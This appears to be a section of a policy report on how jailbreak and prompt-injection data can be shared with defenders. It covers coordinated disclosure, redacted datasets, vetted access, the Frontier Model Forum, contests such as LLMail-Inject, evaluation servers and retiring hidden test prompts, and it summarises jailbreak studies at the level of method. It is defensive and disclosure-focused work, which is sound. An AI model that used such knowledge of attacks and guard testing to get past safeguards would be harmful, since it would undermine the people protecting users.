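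Publicity about the technique probably did little harm in this case. News reports had described it by 15 June, but Fable 5 was already offline and came back with a new classifier. Other developers can't count on that protection, because it left Anthropic's customers without the model for nearly three weeks.

The episode also shows that a fix can interfere with harmless use. Moussouris wrote that the flaw "cannot meaningfully be fixed" without weakening the model for defenders. Anthropic says its new classifier blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases but also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic did not say how many more, so outsiders cannot judge whether the fix justifies the disruption to defenders' work.

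## Ways to share jailbreak data short of publication

A published jailbreak does the most harm when it still works and anyone can read it. Holders of jailbreak data can reduce this harm and still share the data by delaying release, removing parts of it or choosing who receives it. Depending on the method, a small developer of guard models may receive the full dataset or nothing.

### Coordinated disclosure

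In coordinated disclosure, the finder of a flaw tells the affected developer privately, then tells the public after a fixed period. In software security, this period is usually 30, 60 or 90 days, according to Goel and colleagues. The developer gets time to build a fix, but the deadline puts pressure on slow developers and lets the finder take public credit even if the developer never answers.

MLCommons adopted only the first half of this norm for its draft jailbreak test. It told the owners of the tested systems but set no date for telling anyone else. A deadline would have made less sense here than in software, though, because the owners could not patch open-weight models already in use.

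The non-profit evaluator Transluce follows the software norm more closely. Under its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, dated August 2026, it generally publishes serious flaws, including universal jailbreaks, within 60 days of notifying the developer. It may also tell other developers whose systems could have the same flaw. But it may withhold details that would mainly help attackers, especially if nobody can patch the system, and it may keep some attack prompts private to check later whether a fix works.

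Coordinated disclosure needs a developer who accepts reports. Barton-Cooper and Gleave wrote in August 2026 that only OpenAI and Anthropic offered a specific way to report jailbreaks. Both companies ran bounty programmes for jailbreaks concerning biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, and these programmes required a confidentiality agreement. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, excluded jailbreaks from any vulnerability programmes they had. Google relied on the feedback buttons in its products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried these buttons, but received no acknowledgement and found no way to describe a method rather than a single bad answer.

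Anthropic has different rules for cyberattack jailbreaks. After the dispute over Fable 5, it opened an unpaid channel for reporting them that requires no confidentiality agreement. People who report a jailbreak may tell other developers, and may tell the public once they have coordinated the timing with Anthropic. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference to outside pressure rather than to the severity of the risk. The danger of a leaked weapons jailbreak could also explain part of the difference, but it doesn't explain why the bounty's terms forbid participants to discuss a jailbreak even after Anthropic has fixed it.

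If a jailbreak works on several companies' models, the finder usually has to notify each of them. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 AI flaw-reporting systems run by developers, security organisations and incident databases. Eight coordinated with other organisations, nine allowed public disclosure and three accepted anonymous reports. The forms had 7 to 53 fields, but most had no standard field for the model's version or the product through which the tester reached it.

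Longpre had already complained in a 2025 paper that AI flaw reporting was complicated and disconnected. The team consulted 49 experts and then designed FLARE-AI, an open-source form that produces one standard report. Finders can send the report to several developers, coordinators and databases at once, or download it and handle it themselves. Because the reports share a format, someone could eventually assemble them into a corpus. For now they go to organisations that fix or catalogue flaws, but not to independent guard builders.

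People who test models without permission may also lose their accounts or face legal action, because probing for harmful answers usually breaks a developer's usage policy. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), also led by Longpre, asks developers to commit to a legal safe harbour for good-faith research that follows established practice for disclosing flaws, and a technical safe harbour that protects the researcher's account. The most important condition is that a company must not be the sole judge of good faith, as Meta and Anthropic could be under their terms at the time. Safe harbours release no data by themselves, but they would let more people outside the companies collect and report jailbreaks.

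Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an independent clearing house, modelled on CERT/CC, which has coordinated fixes for software flaws since 1988. It would grade each jailbreak, notify every affected laboratory and the relevant government bodies together, and help the finder publish once the waiting period ended. Each added recipient makes an early leak more likely, so the clearing house would have to limit whom it tells. It would also host datasets for laboratories to share with each other for training classifiers. Opening these datasets to guard-model suppliers as well would probably help small defenders more than any other part of the plan.

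### Redacted release

A holder of jailbreak data can publish straight away but leave out the most dangerous parts. *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2024) released 2,912 prompts from 537 successful conversations, an average of about five user messages each.

Experienced testers at Scale AI produced the conversations by attacking versions of a small open-weight chat model protected by published defences. For most tasks, each tester had up to 30 minutes per harmful request. Reviewers and a language model then checked the claimed successes. One defence had withstood every automated attack in its original paper, but the testers broke it on 70.4% of requests. The two results come from different set-ups, so they are only roughly comparable, but the conversations clearly contain something the automated attacks missed.

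Each record has the tester's main tactic, chosen from a list of seven, and the time the attack took. It also has the tester's note explaining the approach and mentioning other ideas they tried. Such notes are rare in public datasets and would help a defender who wants to write imitations.

Before release, Li and colleagues deleted all the model's answers and removed many conversations about biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Lawyers helped them check the rest against US export-control rules. They also told the defences' developers about the results in advance, a form of coordinated disclosure.

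Deleting the answers keeps dangerous information out of the file, but anyone can still send the prompts to a model and collect new answers. Li and colleagues accepted this risk, arguing that many other hand-written jailbreaks already circulate. Chao and colleagues had made a similar argument for their own release.

The deletions hurt defenders more than attackers. They leave no data for training a guard that reads the model's answers. Even a guard that reads only the user's messages may be hard to train, since later messages often respond to what the model has just written. A builder can replay the messages on another model, but if that model replies differently, the next message may no longer fit. The dataset also lacks the subjects for which developers most want guards. A builder can take the tactics from it, but has to look elsewhere for the weapons questions and for harmless conversations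 to go with them.

### Access on application

Some holders share the full data only with approved applicants who accept certain terms. Applicants usually have to explain who they are and why they want the data, as with Lakera's PINT inputs and most of AILuminate's practice prompts.

*ADVERSA* (2026) tested models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI with attacks spread over several messages. Its author withholds the prompts that worked because attackers could use them, but will consider requests from researchers who want to replicate the study. Only verified AI safety researchers can get summaries of two of the harmful goals. The author did not notify the three companies before publication because the tactics were already well known.

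*Unvalidated Trust* (2025) has a more formal, two-tier system. Anyone can read the test protocol, the scoring rules and cleaned-up prompts. Only peer reviewers and the affected companies receive the full transcripts, which the companies can use to build fixes and to check later that old flaws have not returned. The researchers can also give recipients a cryptographic commitment, a short code computed from the archive. An altered archive would no longer match the code, so an auditor can confirm that everyone received the same data without making it public.

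MLCommons similarly keeps the attacks, answers, human labels and scores from its finished jailbreak test for authorised auditors and researchers, according to *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*. The paper mentions only one review so far, in which a member organisation looked at how the team had implemented the attacks.

Most of this access is for checking results. A peer reviewer can confirm that a jailbreak worked but can't use the transcripts to train a guard model. Defenders need terms that explicitly allow training, and the holder then has to keep the training data separate from any data it still uses for testing.

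Holders have good reason to keep the list of recipients short, because each recipient adds to the risk of a leak. Suppose each has a 0.5% chance of leaking the data in a given year, independently of the others. With six recipients, the chance of at least one leak that year is about 3%. With 200, it is about 63%. A scheme that reached most small defenders would therefore be much better suited to jailbreaks that developers have already patched than to ones that still work on a leading model.

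Vetting also tends to favour people with a university or company behind them. An independent researcher or a new firm may be trustworthy but have no credentials that the data holder recognises.

### Exchange among large developers

The Frontier Model Forum passes jailbreak data between companies that already have a lot of it. Its executive director told a congressional subcommittee in June that it had six members: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI (Meserole, 2026). Sharing under their agreement is voluntary and covers attempts to gain unauthorised access to models, new capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, and flaws such as jailbreaks (Frontier Model Forum, *FMF Information Sharing*).

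There is little public evidence of what the members of the Frontier Model Forum have exchanged. The Forum's February 2026 update mentioned jailbreak repositories but gave no number of jailbreaks and no example of a defence that had improved. The Forum had also used shared information to prepare guidance and evaluation datasets on dual-use biology and cybersecurity prompts, and it hoped to say more about these later in the year. The agreement is not public, according to a forum comment headed *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem*. Barton-Cooper and Gleave have asked for figures on how much the members use the channel.

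FAR.AI's tests suggest that belonging to the Forum is not enough to make a company's models hard to break. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, published sixteen months after the agreement, reported that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was far cheaper to break than the models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Perhaps nobody had shared the relevant attacks with Google, or perhaps Google had them but had not yet built a good enough defence; outsiders can't tell which. The cheapest model to break, Grok 4.5, comes from a company outside the Forum.

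The risk of a leak is probably low, since only six large firms take part and they exchange the material in confidence. The firms may still hesitate to share. In a brief on information sharing, the Frontier Model Forum (2026) called for clearer legal protection for companies that share information. It also described how a developer might choose to warn a government agency about early test results.

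The Forum does not yet share with non-members, but it plans to, starting with other companies that build frontier models. It also wants to develop tools for the wider field that are too sensitive to publish. The plan does not mention guard-model suppliers, though they might qualify for these tools.

### Contests with later release

Organisers can collect many attacks through a contest and publish them when it ends. LLMail-Inject asked participants to write emails that would trick an AI email assistant into doing something its user had not requested. According to Microsoft's *Announcing the winners of the Adaptive Prompt Injection Challenge (LLMail-Inject)* (2025), the contest ran from December 2024 until February 2025 as an official competition of an academic conference. The organisers have since released the code and all 208,095 unique attacks, which came from 839 participants.

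The release contains prompt injections rather than jailbreaks, so it is of limited use for training a jailbreak guard. But a jailbreak contest could copy two of its features. Participants attacked several defences and could adapt to each one, so the data show how people respond when a defence stops them. The dataset is also complete, whereas most collections keep only the attacks that somebody found interesting.

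The average participant submitted 248 attacks, many of them presumably variations on a few ideas. If a guard's results on attacks by the same person had a correlation of 0.3, the 208,095 attacks would be equivalent to about 2,800 independent ones, by the formula for clustered samples. That is still a large number of human-devised attacks for a small team to get for free.

While a contest is running, the organiser sees every attack, and each participant sees only their own. Participants can post their entries elsewhere, so the organiser can't guarantee secrecy. Once the contest data are released, attackers and defenders can both use them.

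LLMail-Inject could release all its data because its email assistant was simulated and a successful attack produced nothing dangerous. But the records of a contest about weapons would contain both working jailbreaks and harmful answers. The organiser could redact the answers, as Li and colleagues did, and give developers time to respond before publishing the prompts. The organiser could also use harmless targets, such as a password to extract, but people may attack a model's weapons safeguards differently.

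### Evaluation servers

Defenders can also learn from hidden prompts without receiving them. With an evaluation server, a defender uploads a guard model to the tester's computers. The tester runs the hidden attacks and harmless prompts through the guard, then reports the share of attacks caught for each tactic and the rate of false alarms. The guard has to run on the tester's machines because a defender's own server could record the prompts.

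Suppose the test has 6,000 attacks, with 300 for each of 20 tactics. If the guard catches 90% of the attacks that use one tactic, the 95% margin of error is about 3.4 percentage points. That is precise enough for a defender to see that the guard catches 90% of one kind of attack and 60% of another. The defender can then have a language model write training examples for the tactic the guard misses more often.

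No public jailbreak test seems to offer this service to guard builders yet. The MLCommons test comes closest, but it tests chat systems rather than guards. Version 1.0 covers eight open-weight systems and gives results for each category of attack, averaged over all eight. Role-play and template attacks were among the most effective, as were attacks that put the request inside a structured format. MLCommons does not publish each system's results by category because it could not give them a proper margin of error. Its judge still made too many errors, and the test had only 24 starting requests for each type of harm. MLCommons plans to publish these results once it can give a proper margin of error.

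A server for guards that read prompts would avoid the problem with the judge, because the tester already knows which prompts are attacks and nobody has to decide whether a model's answer was harmful. The tester would still have to explain each tactic, but could do this without revealing its chosen attacks by using MLCommons' public classification, which has eight categories and 17 more specific mechanisms.

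Scoring mainly leaks information about the hidden set. Repeated scoring makes any closed test less reliable, and reporting twenty scores per run reveals more than reporting one. Limiting each defender to two runs a year would slow this. The defender also has to trust the tester with the guard. That isn't a problem for a guard that anyone can download, but a company that sells access to a secret model may refuse. A neutral host would help, since companies are unlikely to hand their product to a competitor such as Lakera.

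### Retiring hidden prompts

A closed test can become a source of training data if the tester regularly publishes its oldest prompts. Suppose a tester has 12,000 hidden prompts, and every six months it publishes the oldest 3,000 and replaces them with new ones. Defenders receive 6,000 prompts a year, and the tester has to write as many new ones. The whole set is replaced after two years. At each change, 9,000 prompts stay the same, so the tester can use them to compare scores from before and after.

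The difficulty is the delay. Once the original prompts have gone, each new prompt stays hidden for:

12,000 hidden prompts / 6,000 retired per year = 2 years

A defender who relied on this source would always be two years behind the tester's newest tactics. Old prompts are still useful because many attackers reuse old methods, but defenders can't use them to learn about new ones.

The tester could instead choose prompts to retire at random. About 750 of the newest 3,000 would then become public after six months. If those 3,000 contained ten new tactics in equal numbers, defenders would receive about 75 examples of each, which is plenty to imitate. Defenders most want to see these new tactics, but the tester most needs to hide them, because the 2,250 prompts that stayed hidden would no longer test a guard on unfamiliar tactics.

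A smaller hidden set would shorten the delay without requiring anyone to write more prompts. With 3,000 hidden prompts and the same 6,000 new ones a year, each prompt would stay secret for six months. For a system that withstands 90% of attacks, the margin of error on the overall score would rise from about 0.5 to 1.1 percentage points. Many testers could accept that, although scores for individual tactics would also become less precise.

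Finding new tactics twice a year is probably much harder than writing the 6,000 prompts, which would take about three weeks at Toloka's pace. Before each release, the tester should also check whether the retired prompts still work on widely used open-weight models.

### Which arrangements reach small defenders

Arrangements for sharing the newest jailbreaks mostly send them to large developers. Coordinated disclosure gives a new jailbreak to the company whose model it broke, and the Forum's members exchange theirs with each other. This sharing can make widely used models safer, which benefits the public, but independent guard builders get no training data from it unless someone later publishes the details.

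Anyone can use redacted releases, contests and retired prompts, and small defenders gain the most from them because they start with the least. However, the data from these sources are old or lack detail. Evaluation servers would give small teams current information, but only teams able to turn a low score into new training examples could use it. Access on application could provide complete and recent data, though in practice it has mostly gone to people who check research results.

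A tester could combine several of these methods by reporting a new tactic to the affected developers immediately, scoring outside guards against it over the next 90 days, and then publishing redacted prompts. A small defender would know within weeks that its guard had a weakness and would have examples within months.

| Arrangement | Who receives what, and when | What can leak | Who is left out | Who gains most |
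|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinated disclosure | The affected developer gets the jailbreak at once; the public may get details after 30 to 90 days | A jailbreak that has no fix yet | Guard builders, at least until publication | The developer of the attacked model |
| Redacted release | Everyone gets the prompts at once, without answers or the most dangerous subjects | Prompts that still work | Nobody, though guards that read answers gain little | Small defenders and academics |
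| Access on application | Approved applicants get full data once they accept the terms | The full data, with a risk that grows with each recipient | People without recognised credentials | Auditors and academics |
| Frontier Model Forum | Six large developers get what other members choose to share | Confidential jailbreaks, though few firms hold them | Other developers, guard builders and academics | Firms that already have data |
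| Contest with later release | Everyone gets the entries after the contest ends | Entries that participants post early; attacks that still work | Everyone except the organiser, until release | Small defenders |
| Evaluation server | A guard builder gets scores by tactic after each run | Hints about the hidden prompts, through repeated scoring | Companies that will not hand over their guard | Small defenders who can write their own examples |
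| Retired test prompts | Everyone gets 6,000 prompts a year, two years after they entered the test | Prompts that still work on unpatched models | Nobody, though the newest tactics stay hidden | Small defenders |
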